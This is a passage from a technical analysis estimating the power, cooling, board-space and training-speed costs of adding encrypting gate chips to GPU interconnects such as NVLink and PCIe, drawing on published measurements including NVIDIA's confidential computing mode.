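Encryption needs much less energy than the transceivers. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting AI models on small devices, projects 0.5 pJ per bit for an AES-256 engine on a 28 nm process, excluding authentication. An engine that handles 179 Gb/s would draw 90 mW and occupy 0.04 mm². The earlier estimate from counting logic gates, 4 W for an H100's NVLink, is close to this at 0.55 pJ per bit. If authentication adds 50% to *Tessera*'s figure, the total is 0.75 pJ per bit, or 11 W on Blackwell. An engine built on a newer process should need less.

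At least one measurement exists, though it is old. *53 Gbps native GF(24)2 composite-field AES-encrypt/decrypt accelerator for content-protection* (Mathew, Sheikh and colleagues, 2011) describes an engine built on a 45 nm process that drew 125 mW while encrypting 38 Gb/s with a 256-bit key, or 3.3 pJ per bit. At that rate, encryption would add 47 W to a Blackwell GPU.

Running their engine at a lower voltage saves energy but requires more area. At less than a third of the original voltage, it used only about 0.5 pJ per bit, but its speed fell to 0.8 Gb/s. Covering Blackwell's NVLink at that speed would take 18,000 engines and more than 900 mm² of silicon on the old process. A practical design would lower the voltage much less and use somewhat more engines than at the original voltage, each at a somewhat lower clock speed.

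A gate might also be held by someone who wants to break it, so its cipher engines need protection from physical attack. *A 100-Gbps Fault-Injection Attack-Resistant AES-256 Engine* (2023) describes an attack that used laser pulses to cause errors in an unprotected engine and recovered the key from the faulty output. Adding circuits that check the arithmetic made the laser attack 111 times slower without reducing the engine's speed. Even building every engine twice and comparing the results would raise the cipher's power only from 11 W to about 22 W, still far below the transceivers' power.

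Attackers can also deduce a key from small variations in a chip's power draw. In *VLSI design of Advanced-Features AES CryptoProcessor*, Nannipieri, Di Matteo and colleagues defend against this by skipping clock cycles at random, which makes the measurements harder to line up. They chose this method because it needs little circuitry, and they warn that complete protection carries a very high overhead. On a link that never pauses, a gate would need spare engines to make up for the skipped cycles.

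The power used by packet logic and buffers is harder to estimate because vendors don't publish it separately. Storing each bit in on-chip memory and reading it back might take 0.2 pJ. Checking 23 billion headers per second, at perhaps 100 pJ each, adds about 2 W on Blackwell. Including error correction and the wiring across the chip, a total of 1 pJ per bit seems a generous allowance, which gives 14 W.

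| Part of a Blackwell gate | Energy per bit | Power | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving and resending | 5.4 pJ | 77 W | 75% |
| Packet logic and buffers | 1.0 pJ | 14 W | 14% |
| Encryption and authentication | 0.75 pJ | 11 W | 11% |
| **Total** | **7.1 pJ** | **103 W** | |

The allowances for logic and encryption could both be wrong by a factor of two without changing which part dominates.

### The penalty for using an FPGA

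An FPGA runs more slowly than a custom chip, so it needs far more circuitry to encrypt a fast link. CAST's *AES-GCM Authenticated Encrypt/Decrypt Engine* lists a 96 Gb/s version that uses 18,537 logic blocks on an Agilex FPGA. A Blackwell gate would need 150 copies, or 2.8 million blocks, about twice as many as the largest Agilex chips hold.

By a common rule of thumb, FPGA logic also draws about ten times as much power as the same circuit in custom silicon, because every signal passes through configurable switches. The 25 W for packet logic and encryption would become 250 W. An FPGA's transceivers are fixed circuits, so they don't draw this extra power, but a Blackwell gate would need gearboxes on both sides to split the 200 Gb/s lanes. Each gearbox receives and resends every bit, which triples the transceiver power from 77 W to about 230 W. In total, the prototype would draw nearly 500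 W for one GPU.

On PCIe Gen6, without gearboxes, the same calculation gives just under 50 W. Some FPGAs could use less power because they also have fixed encryption circuits. Intel devices with these circuits have two encryption subsystems each, which would help a gate on PCIe or on a network card but are probably far too few for NVLink.

### Inside the GPU's package

Short wires need much less signal processing. Lin, Peng and colleagues (2024) designed a 112 Gb/s transceiver for connections shorter than 50 mm. The signal loses less than 10 dB over that distance, so at least a tenth of its power arrives, compared with as little as one thirty-thousandth on a bad copper channel. Their chip used about 2.2 pJ per bit, even on an old 28 nm process.

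Newer estimates are lower still. Bernadskiy and colleagues allow 1 pJ per bit for short-reach transceivers and 0.5 pJ per bit for a direct connection between neighbouring dies. *CLIPGen* (2026), a model of links between chiplets, estimates about 0.77 pJ per bit for a 30 mm connection on a 16 nm process. In that model, the energy rises almost in proportion to distance.

A gate built as a chiplet would add one such connection, between the GPU die and the transceivers that drive the copper. A gate on the GPU die wouldn't add any, because it could process the data before the existing transceivers turn it into a fast serial signal. The only extra wiring would be a short detour, which the allowance for packet logic covers.

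| Blackwell gate | Moving the data | Logic and encryption | Total per GPU | Total for 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chip | 77 W | 25 W | 103 W | 7.4 kW |
| Chiplet, at 0.5 pJ per bit | 7 W | 25 W | 32 W | 2.3 kW |
| Block on the GPU die | – | 25 W | 25 W | 1.8 kW |

The on-die total is probably too high. The GPU already unpacks packets and corrects errors, and Blackwell can encrypt its NVLink traffic, so a block that used those circuits would add only the power for its own checks.

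Copper links without gates may also lose some of their power advantage. Bernadskiy and colleagues expect passive copper to reach only tens of centimetres at 448 Gb/s, the next step in lane speed, so longer copper links would need retimers. If NVIDIA had to add retimers to NVLink, a gate could replace them, and the net added power would again be close to what the gate's logic and encryption use.

### What NVIDIA saved by using copper

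NVIDIA designed the NVL72 to avoid extra chips on these links. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said when announcing the rack in March 2024 that an optical version would need 20 kW for transceivers and retimers just to drive the spine, NVIDIA's name for the bundle of NVLink cables (Patel and Nishball, 2024, *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman*). He added that 20 kW makes "a huge difference" in a 120 kW rack (Chiang, *NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*).

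The 20 kW figure is plausible. The 72 GPUs exchange up to 1,037 Tb/s through the spine, so 20 kW is about 19 pJ per bit. Bernadskiy and colleagues give 16 pJ per bit for an optical module, which would come to 16.6 kW. At Kohli and Teissier's 10 pJ per bit, the total would be only 10.4 kW, so a rack designed today might save less by avoiding optics.

Huang described the copper as free, and the cables themselves use no power, but the circuits that drive them do. At Kohli and Teissier's figure of 5 pJ per bit, the transceivers in the GPUs and switches already use 5.2 kW. A gate on every GPU would retime every signal once more, which would add about the same amount again. That is about 1 W for each of the spine's 5,184 cables, which each carry 200 Gb/s in one direction.

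Complete gates on a Blackwell rack would draw 7.4 kW, cancelling 37% of the saving that Huang announced. On Rubin, they would draw 14.8 kW, cancelling 74% of it. Gates on the GPU die would cancel only 9% on Blackwell.

### Cooling and board space

The rack's water supply could easily absorb the extra heat. Chiang's notes give a flow of 2 litres per second, entering at 25 °C and leaving at 45 °C. These figures must be rounded, because 120 kW would warm that much water by only about 14 °C. Another 7.4 kW would add 0.9 °C.

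Getting the gate's heat into the water takes more work. A compute tray holds four GPUs, so a separate gate for each would add about 410 W to the tray, and every gate would need contact with a liquid-cooled plate. One chip that served two GPUs would give off about 205 W. Spread over an 800 mm² die, like that of an NVLink switch, this is about 26 W per square centimetre. A Blackwell GPU, with two dies of about that size, gives off roughly three times as much per square centimetre. Existing cooling technology could therefore handle the heat, but the tray would need new plates and pipes.

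A secure enclosure complicates this because all the heat has to cross its wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest either a very thin, heat-conducting layer between the chip and its cooling plate or a larger enclosure around both. In the larger enclosure, liquid could circulate in a sealed loop and pass its heat to the outside supply through a heat exchanger. The temperature difference across an exchanger rises roughly in proportion to the heat, so a gate that adds 8.5% more heat would raise a 10 °C difference to about 10.9 °C. For air-cooled servers, they propose covering the openings with metal foam, which lets air through but gives tools no straight path in. The foam would probably restrict airflow, so the server could handle less additional heat.

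Board space is a bigger obstacle on NVLink than on PCIe. Marvell's sixteen-lane retimer measures 8.9 by 22.8 mm and needs three supply voltages. Matching a Blackwell GPU's bandwidth would take seven of these packages, or about 1,400 mm². A purpose-built chip with faster lanes could be smaller, but it would need 144 high-speed wires in and another 144 out. It would also need voltage regulators, which typically waste about a tenth of the power they deliver, so a 103 W gate would add around 115 W.

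On PCIe, Astera and Marvell build their Gen6 retimers to a standard footprint. A gate with the same footprint could replace a retimer on an existing board if the board could supply and cool about 15 W instead of 11 W, a net increase of less than 4 W per link. A commenter on ServeTheHome's article estimates that retimers could easily add more than 100 W to an eight-accelerator server, about 1% of its 10 kW. Eight complete PCIe gates would draw about 117 W, which is 29 W more than the retimers they replaced.

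### Computing lost under a power cap

Where electricity is plentiful, the extra 103 W per GPU matters little. It uses about 900 kWh a year, which costs about $70 at an assumed 8 cents per kWh, while the GPU itself sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The gates are far more expensive where power is capped.

If a Blackwell rack has to stay at 120 kW, making room for 7.4 kW of gates means cutting the power of its GPUs, which draw up to 86.4 kW, by 8.6%, from 1,200 W to about 1,097 W each. The slowdown would usually be smaller, because a chip running at a lower clock speed can also run at a lower voltage. In the ideal case, power falls with the cube of the clock speed, and the GPU slows by only 3%. Real GPUs also power their memory and links and leak some current, so work limited by computation would slow by 3% to 8.6%, or by 0.7% to 2.1% with gates on the GPU die. Work limited by memory might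 slow less.

A data centre with a fixed power supply could instead install fewer racks. A site with 120 MW for its computers could run 1,000 ordinary Blackwell racks, 985 with gates on the GPU dies, or 942 with separate gate chips. Using separate chips would reduce the site's computing capacity by 5.8%, before counting any slowdown from delay. That is more than the 5% burden that Petrie and Aarne thought acceptable under regulation.

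Larger racks, such as the 600 kW rack planned for 2027 that NVIDIA displayed in March 2025, will not solve this. *GTC 2025 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) explains that fitting more power within reach of copper NVLink cables lets a rack produce more output per kilowatt. Separate gates would use some of that scarce space and power. Their share of the rack's power depends on each GPU's link bandwidth per watt. Rubin doubled the link bandwidth per GPU, so the share rises unless GPU power also doubles or transceivers become more efficient.

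## How do added delay and lost bandwidth slow training?

A gate that adds 100 ns per crossing would probably slow a large training run by less than 1%, because most of the run's messages take far longer than 100 ns to send. Losing 5% of the link's bandwidth would usually slow training more, by roughly 1% in the example below and by up to 5% where the network is already the bottleneck. Added delay matters most for workloads that send many small messages, such as generating text during reinforcement learning.

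### Four ways to divide the work

A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so developers split the work in up to four ways at once. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for the traffic each method produces.

In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model, and the groups all-reduce their gradients at every training step. For a model with *P* parameters, each copy receives nearly 2*P* numbers per step, however much text it processed.

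In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each large matrix multiplication. Each GPU produces partial sums, which the group must all-reduce before the model can continue. A typical layer needs two of these all-reduces in the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and two in the backward pass, which computes the gradients.

Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs, and each GPU passes its results to the next. This produces little traffic, but the later GPUs are idle until the first results reach them. Developers therefore split each batch into microbatches that follow each other through the pipeline. In a simple schedule with *p* stages and *m* microbatches, each GPU is idle for (*p* − 1)/(*p* − 1 + *m*) of the time, which is 18% for 8 stages and 32 microbatches.

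Mixture-of-experts models send each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Expert parallelism places these experts on different GPUs. Each layer then needs two all-to-alls, which are collectives in which every GPU sends different data to every other. The first delivers the tokens and the second returns the results.

The table gives message sizes for a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token. The assumed setup uses two bytes per number, microbatches of 4,096 tokens and tensor parallelism over eight GPUs.

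| Method | Operation | Data per operation | Frequency | Can it overlap with computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | All-reduce | 17.5 GB per GPU, usually in pieces | Once per training step | Mostly |
| Tensor | All-reduce | 67 MB | Four per layer and microbatch | Very little |
| Pipeline | Direct transfer | 67 MB, or 8.4 MB per GPU if the eight share it | Two per stage boundary and microbatch | Mostly |
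| Expert (if the model had experts) | All-to-all | 67 MB for each expert that a token visits | Four per layer and microbatch | Partly |

A communication delay doesn't slow training if the GPU has other work to do in the meantime. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so GPUs can exchange that layer's gradients while they compute the gradients for earlier layers. A tensor-parallel all-reduce is harder to overlap with computation because the next multiplication depends on its result.

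Developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one NVLink group. How much other parallelism fits there depends on the machine. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a cluster with eight GPUs per NVLink group, where any wider parallel group has to use the cluster network. In an NVL72, that wider group could stay on NVLink. The same job could therefore send that group's traffic through the NVLink gates in one cluster and through the PCIe gates beside the network cards in another.

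Messages in real runs are often smaller than those in the table. *NIXT* (2026) recorded the collectives in a 340-billion-parameter training run on 2,048 GPUs. The most common were 18 MB all-gathers among eight GPUs over NVLink and 13 MB all-gathers among 32 GPUs over network cards.

### What a gate adds to a ring all-reduce

In a ring all-reduce, each of *N* GPUs cuts its data into *N* chunks and passes one chunk to its neighbour at every step. For the first *N* − 1 steps, each GPU adds its own numbers to the chunk it receives and passes the sum on. Every GPU then holds one finished chunk, and another *N* − 1 steps carry the finished chunks to everyone. If each step has a fixed delay *a*, and each GPU sends at *B* bytes per second, an all-reduce of *S* bytes takes

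time = 2(*N* − 1)*a* + 2((*N* − 1)/*N*)(*S*/*B*).

The first term depends only on delay and the second only on bandwidth. Suppose eight Blackwell GPUs have *B* = 900 GB/s and a gate beside each GPU adds 100 ns. Every chunk crosses both the sender's gate and the receiver's, which adds 200 ns to each of the 14 steps and 2.8 µs to the all-reduce.

For 1 GB, the bandwidth term is 1.94 ms, and the gates' 2.8 µs delay is only 0.14% of that. For 64 KB, the bandwidth term is 0.12 µs, and the gates add more than twenty times as much. But GPUs never finish a small all-reduce that quickly, because they also need time to start each step and to detect that data has arrived. Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every Microsecond Matters*, measured 11.0 µs for a small ring all-reduce on four Blackwell GPUs with NCCL, NVIDIA's standard communication library, or about 1.8 µs for each of the six steps. The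 next table uses this per-step time for *a* and compares the gates' delay with a 5% loss of bandwidth.

| Size of all-reduce | Time without gates | Added by 100 ns gates | Added by a 5% bandwidth loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 KB | 26 µs | 2.8 µs (11%) | under 0.01 µs |
| 1 MB | 28 µs | 2.8 µs (10%) | 0.1 µs (0.4%) |
| 67 MB | 156 µs | 2.8 µs (1.8%) | 7 µs (4.4%) |
| 1 GB | 1,970 µs | 2.8 µs (0.1%) | 102 µs (5.2%) |

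The two costs are equal at about 27 MB. Below that size, a designer should reduce delay first, and above it, protect bandwidth.

The formula simplifies how NCCL handles large messages. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the library divides a message among parallel channels, and each channel repeats the ring procedure whenever its share exceeds its buffer, which is 4 MiB in the mode for large messages. With sixteen channels, a 1 GB all-reduce would take fifteen rounds. If every round incurred the full 2.8 µs, the gates would add 42 µs, or about 2%. The actual delay should be smaller, because NCCL also cuts each chunk into slices and forwards one slice while the next is still arriving.

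### Methods with fewer steps

A ring is a poor choice for small messages because the number of steps grows with the number of GPUs. In a tree, GPUs add up their data in pairs on the way to a root, which then sends the result back down, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of GPUs. But NCCL's trees may not branch inside a server. *Synthesizing Optimal Collective Algorithms* (2020) found that on NVIDIA's DGX-1, an early eight-GPU server, they were simple chains and no better than rings.

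On a switched NVLink network, every GPU can reach every other directly, which allows even fewer steps. In a one-shot all-reduce, each GPU sends all its data to every other GPU, then computes the full sum itself. In a two-shot all-reduce, each GPU sums one slice of the data, and the GPUs then exchange the summed slices.

The NVLink switch can also do the summing. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) divides this method into four phases. The GPUs confirm that their data is ready, each GPU requests the sum of one slice from the switch, each broadcasts its slice, and all confirm that the writes have arrived. With a gate between each GPU and the switch, the request and its reply cross a gate four times, and each of the other phases crosses a gate twice. At 100 ns per crossing, the ten crossings add 1.0 µs.

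| Method | Added delay, 8 GPUs | Added delay, 72 GPUs | Data each GPU sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2.8 µs | 28.4 µs | about 2*S* |
| Binary tree | 1.2 µs | 2.4 µs | about 2*S* |
| Two-shot | 0.4 µs | 0.4 µs | about 2*S* |
| One-shot | 0.2 µs | 0.2 µs | (*N* − 1)*S* |
| In-switch reduction | 1.0 µs | 1.0 µs | about *S* |

The one-shot and two-shot figures assume software like that of Shen and colleagues, which needs no separate confirmation phases. A one-shot all-reduce has a short delay but creates a lot of traffic. Among 72 GPUs, each sends 71 times the message size, so the method suits only small messages.

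*Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) measured a 64 KiB all-reduce inside one server at 24.0 µs with a ring and 8.8 µs with in-switch reduction. An encrypting gate that ruled out in-switch reduction would therefore add about 15 µs to this all-reduce, many times the delay of the gate itself.

A gate could also cause NCCL to turn off one of its faster modes. Hu and colleagues describe LL128, in which the sender packs 120 bytes of data and an 8-byte flag into a single write. The receiver watches for the flag, so it doesn't need a separate signal that the data is complete. This works only if the hardware never splits or reorders these 128-byte writes, and NCCL turns the mode off on systems where that isn't guaranteed. NCCL's mode for large messages takes about 6 µs per step, compared with about 2 µs for LL128. Falling back to it would add 56 µs to a ring of eight GPUs, twenty times the 2.8 µs that the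 gates themselves add. It would be worse if a gate split writes while LL128 was still on, because the receiver could accept incomplete data.

### From one all-reduce to a training step

The 80-layer model above needs 320 tensor-parallel all-reduces per microbatch across the forward and backward passes. If nothing overlaps, the gates add 320 × 2.8 µs, or about 0.9 ms.

Whether that matters depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a microbatch of 4,096 tokens takes 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations. Eight GPUs that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second need 215 ms to compute this and another 50 ms for the all-reduces. The gates' delay adds 0.3% to this total. A 5% loss of bandwidth adds 2.2 ms, or 0.8%. Together they add about 1.2%, which is within the 1 to 2% that Petrie and Aarne guessed would be tolerable in typical scenarios.

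Smaller microbatches make the gates' delay a larger share of training time. With 512 tokens, computation and communication take about 40 ms in total, but the number of all-reduces stays the same, so the gates still add 0.9 ms, or 2.2%. Developers sometimes need small microbatches to save memory or to keep a long pipeline busy.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They calculate that one matrix multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B, a large open model from 2023, took about 1 ms on each GPU. An all-reduce on eight GPUs has a delay of around 10 µs, which they consider much too small to matter for training runs of that time. Adding 2.8 µs to that delay would not change their conclusion.

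### Evidence from slower networks

No published study appears to have added delay to NVLink and measured the effect on training. The closest evidence comes from the cluster network, where a gate on PCIe would add delay.

*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari et al., 2026) recorded the communication of real training jobs and calculated how long each job would take at other network delays and bandwidths, with NVLink's speed kept fixed. For Llama 70B on 128 GPUs, the time per step hardly changed until the network's delay reached about 100 µs. For Grok, a 314-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 4,096 GPUs, step time began to rise at about 50 µs. Delays in real cluster networks are usually below both thresholds.

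Gates on the PCIe links at both ends would slow Grok's training by at most about 0.05%, even if the training could absorb none of the added delay. Each extra microsecond of delay above 50 µs lengthened a training step by about 22,500 µs, because about 22,500 messages had to cross the network one after another. At that rate, the 60 to 220 ns that the gates add per message would lengthen a step of about 11 seconds by at most 5 ms.

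Bonato and colleagues also modelled a network that is usually fast but occasionally slow, which resembles a gate that pauses some messages to inspect them. Grok slowed by at most 1% when 1% of messages took 250 µs instead of 5 µs, and by 5% when 10% of messages did. They interpolated these results between a fast and a slow network, so the model may miss the effect of one late message holding up thousands of GPUs.

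Bandwidth barely affected Grok's time per step, but Llama's roughly halved when the network went from 100 to 200 Gb/s. This means that the network was the bottleneck for Llama over that range, and that a 5% loss of bandwidth would make each step nearly 5% longer. Above 800 Gb/s, more bandwidth brought little benefit. Bonato and colleagues also give a slowdown of nearly 30 times at 20 Gb/s, which looks like an error, because in a model like theirs, cutting bandwidth to a tenth of the 200 Gb/s baseline can't make a job more than ten times slower.

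Their method calculates the shortest possible time, assuming no congestion, and its results for Grok differed from measurements on real hardware by about 9% on average. That error is much larger than the effect of a gate, so the calculations are better evidence of where a network becomes a bottleneck than of exact percentages.

*TRANSIT* (2026) compared training speeds with 400 Gb/s and 100 Gb/s network cards. A job on 24 GPUs used sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only a slice of the model and gathers the rest when needed. It ran 1.5 times as fast with the faster cards. A job on 16 GPUs that also used tensor parallelism ran 2.4 times as fast. If training time rises linearly with the inverse of bandwidth, a 5% loss from 400 Gb/s would slow these jobs by about 0.9% and 2.5%. The true slowdown is probably smaller, because overlapping computation can hide a small loss more easily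 than a large one.

Tests over long-distance links, whose delays of milliseconds are thousands of times what a gate would add, show which training methods are most sensitive to delay. *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC* (2026) trained a version of GPT-2 on machines at two sites. Between the most distant pair of sites, data parallelism took 1,375 minutes, compared with 41 minutes when both machines were at one site. Pipeline parallelism took 100 minutes, compared with 29. The long-distance links may also have had less bandwidth. Pipeline parallelism should still be the less sensitive method at shorter delays, because a pipeline sends data between neighbours and can work on another microbatch while it waits.

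How much communication a job can hide also depends on the speed of its links. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) simulated a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 256 GPUs. With 300 GB/s links inside groups of four GPUs and a 200 Gb/s network, computation hid 53% of the communication time. With 1,800 GB/s links, groups of 32 and a 400 Gb/s network, it hid 79%. Doubling both of those speeds and quadrupling the group size raised this only to 81%. A job on the fastest system could probably lose 5% of its bandwidth with little effect, but about a fifth of its communication would still be exposed to any added delay.

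Operators might have trouble noticing a gate. In the training run that *NIXT* recorded, the bandwidth of the 18 MB all-gathers had a standard deviation of 34% of the mean, compared with 7% when the same operation ran alone on the same cluster. On Blackwell, gates would add 1.4 µs to such an all-gather, or about 5% by the ring formula. That is well within normal variation, though unlike random variation, it would slow every operation.

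### The largest possible training runs

A gate could matter more for future models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate how large a three-month training run can become before GPUs have to wait for data. With ordinary cluster networks, the waiting starts at about 10²⁸ operations. In late 2024, they expected the largest runs to reach that size in about three years. Much faster links between servers would raise the limit to about 10³⁰ operations, where delay becomes the problem. Beyond about 10³¹, no number of GPUs can finish a run in three months, because its steps must happen one after another.

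In their formulas, the bandwidth limit is proportional to the fourth power of network bandwidth, so a gate that takes 5% of the bandwidth would lower the limit by 19%. The delay limit is inversely proportional to the square of the time for one matrix multiplication and its communication, which they put at 9 µs. Adding 0.2 µs for a one-shot all-reduce would lower this limit by 4%, and adding 1.0 µs for in-switch reduction would lower it by 19%.

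The largest training runs were growing by a factor of 4.2 per year, so a 19% reduction amounts to less than two months of growth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Larger batches or wider, shallower models would change the limits much more than a gate would.

### DeepSeek's training on H800 chips

The most informative real case involves a much larger loss of bandwidth. To comply with US export rules, NVIDIA sold the H800 in China with NVLink bandwidth cut from the H100's 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company adapted to the lower bandwidth.

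DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient on the slower NVLink, and used pipeline and expert parallelism instead. Its pipeline schedule, DualPipe, overlaps the traffic between experts with computation. Each server also had eight 400 Gb/s network cards to partly make up for the lost bandwidth.

DeepSeek then changed the model to suit the network. NVLink delivered about 160 GB/s each way in practice and each network card about 40 GB/s, so bandwidth between servers was the tighter constraint. V3's 256 experts are spread over eight servers and each token goes to eight experts, so in the worst case a token would have to travel to all eight servers. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then distributes it to the right GPUs. The four-server limit halves the worst-case network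 traffic but narrows the choice of experts for each token.

With these changes, up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processor blocks, about 15%, handled communication instead of training the model. Pipeline idle time took up 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second step, about a tenth. DeepSeek also developed a compressed number format to reduce traffic but didn't use it, because converting numbers to and from it could add 50 to 100% to the communication work.

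The training run still achieved about 44% of the GPUs' theoretical 16-bit computing speed. Zhao and colleagues did not train the same model on H100s, so we don't know how much of the remaining 56% was lost to the slower NVLink. But the run shows that a developer can train a leading model after losing more than half of its NVLink bandwidth, a far greater loss than a well-designed gate should cause.

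But DeepSeek knew the H800's limits in advance and designed its model around them. A developer whose existing software relies on tensor parallelism would have to rewrite it or accept a larger slowdown. The H800 had fewer or slower NVLink connections but no extra device on them, so the case provides little evidence about the effect of added delay.

### Generating text during training

Reinforcement learning is now a large part of training for many models. The model generates many answers, and the developer uses scores for those answers to improve it. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating these answers a critical bottleneck. The model produces one token at a time, so each all-reduce carries little data and must finish before the model can produce the next token.

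Bandwidth is rarely the problem here. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) found that delay limited tensor-parallel text generation on A100 GPUs, and that the workload used only about 150 of NVLink's 600 GB/s.

Shen and colleagues provide the best available measurement of the effect of NVLink delay. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on four Blackwell GPUs and replaced the ring all-reduce, which took 11.0 µs, with a one-shot version that took 2.37 µs. This cut the time per token by 8.7%. By their calculation, each microsecond saved per all-reduce lowers the cost of generating text by about 0.9%. Added delay should raise the cost at the same rate. Gates would add 0.2 µs to the one-shot version and 1.2 µs to the ring, which would raise costs by about 0.2% and 1.1% respectively.

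A fixed delay takes up a larger share of communication time on a faster link. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the two all-to-alls in one layer of V3 need at least 121 µs over a 400 Gb/s network and 6.7 µs over an NVL72's NVLink. Gates would add 0.4 µs to either, which is 0.3% of the first and 6% of the second. Real systems take much longer than these minimum times, so 6% is a worst case.

### What it costs to adapt

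Software can often compensate for a gate, but each method uses up something else.

Combining small messages is the simplest way to reduce the effect of the gate's delay. *Dion3* (2026) timed all-to-alls over NVLink on four H100s and found that even the smallest took about 25 µs, mostly because of work on the host processor. The links reached 80 to 90% of their best speed only with 16 to 32 MiB of data each. Larger messages spread both this overhead and the gate's delay over more data, but the GPUs need memory to collect them, and the first bytes leave later.

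Developers can also replace some tensor parallelism with pipeline parallelism. In the simple schedule above, doubling the pipeline from 8 to 16 stages with the same 32 microbatches raises idle time from 18% to 32%, so this would be a bad way to avoid a 1% delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a schedule that eliminates the idle time but takes about twice as much memory as one common alternative.

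Using fewer GPUs also reduces communication. *TRANSIT* keeps some of the training data in the host's memory so that a job fits on fewer GPUs. With 100 Gb/s network cards, each of eight GPUs ran 44% faster than each of the sixteen in an ordinary setup. But the eight together did 28% less work in the same time, so the run would take longer. The method also sends more data between the GPU and its host, which in many servers would mean more traffic through a PCIe gate.

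Other methods send less data or use spare links. *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025) projects that training a 7-billion-parameter model on sixteen accelerators would run up to 9% faster if the accelerators shared half of their intermediate results, and up to 14% faster if they shared a quarter. Sharing too little could make the model less accurate. *FlexLink* (2025) moves some NVLink traffic onto PCIe, which is often idle during collectives, and reports up to 27% more bandwidth. Any gates on PCIe would have to handle this extra traffic.

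Better software could speed up training by much more than a gate would slow it. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) rewrote the communication and computation code for expert layers to suit the NVL72, which increased throughput by 41% on 512 GPUs in the training system of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. But developers without gates can use the same code, so these gains don't offset the slowdown from a gate. Only changes that hide the gate's own delay or replace the bandwidth it takes do that, and making them takes engineers away from other work.

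## What has link encryption cost on real GPUs?

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is the closest thing to an encrypting gate that anyone has measured. On Blackwell GPUs, it slows text generation by a few per cent with well-tuned software and by more than half in the worst untuned case. Training on eight Blackwell GPUs runs 10 to 30% slower. But much of this slowdown comes from the way the host processor and the GPU exchange data and commands, which an external gate would not affect. The mode also reduces NVLink bandwidth by 11 to 18%, and encryption on the wire may account for only part of that loss.

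Most of the measurements come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. NVIDIA makes the hardware, and Confidential.ai, Tinfoil and Phala offer services built on it. All four benefit if tuned software appears to add almost no overhead, and the service companies also benefit if untuned software looks slow. Outsiders can't easily check the explanations. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

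### What each generation encrypts

The mode protects a workload from the operator of the machine it runs on. The workload runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host processor encrypts so that the operator's software can't read it. The GPU's memory, which is inside the GPU's package, stays unencrypted, but the GPU blocks outside access to it. Computation is therefore almost unaffected. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured matrix multiplication on a B300, a faster version of Blackwell, at 99.8% of its normal speed.

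Hopper and Blackwell both encrypt PCIe traffic between the host and the GPU, but Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that this mode assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVLink switches in a server to one virtual machine. This keeps other users off the NVLink network but wouldn't stop someone with a probe from reading the wires. Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, for up to eight GPUs. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, attributes this to dedicated circuits that run at or near line speed.

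NVIDIA advertises the Vera Rubin NVL72 as its first rack-scale confidential system, one that protects the host processors, the GPUs and NVLink. Nobody appears to have published independent measurements of it. Its host processors connect to the GPUs over chip-to-chip NVLink, so the PCIe results below may not apply to it.

### Staging buffers on PCIe

A GPU normally reads the host's memory directly, without involving the processor. In confidential mode it can't, because the virtual machine's memory is closed to other devices. The driver works around this in three steps:

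1. The host processor encrypts the data with AES-GCM and writes the result to a staging buffer (NVIDIA's term is "bounce buffer") in ordinary shared memory.
2. The GPU's copy engine fetches the encrypted data over PCIe.
3. The GPU decrypts the data, checks the tag and stores the data in its own memory.

Results take the same path in reverse. The extra copying and software encryption make these transfers far slower than direct ones. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a 2026 paper from Confidential.ai, tested a server with eight B200s and found that large transfers ran at about 10 GB/s. On B300s, Yin and Wang measured a drop from 55 to 11 GB/s.

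Throughput is much worse for small transfers. In Confidential.ai's tests, a 4 KB transfer ran at 0.13 GB/s and a 64 KB transfer at 1.86 GB/s. These transfers took about 31 µs and 35 µs respectively, so nearly all of the time is fixed overhead. The cipher itself took only about 3 µs of the 4 KB transfer. This is consistent with Yin and Wang's timing of a 32-byte copy, which took 40 µs with encryption and 17 µs without. They also infer a setup time of about 330 µs per copy from a running text generator, but that figure probably includes time spent waiting behind other copies.

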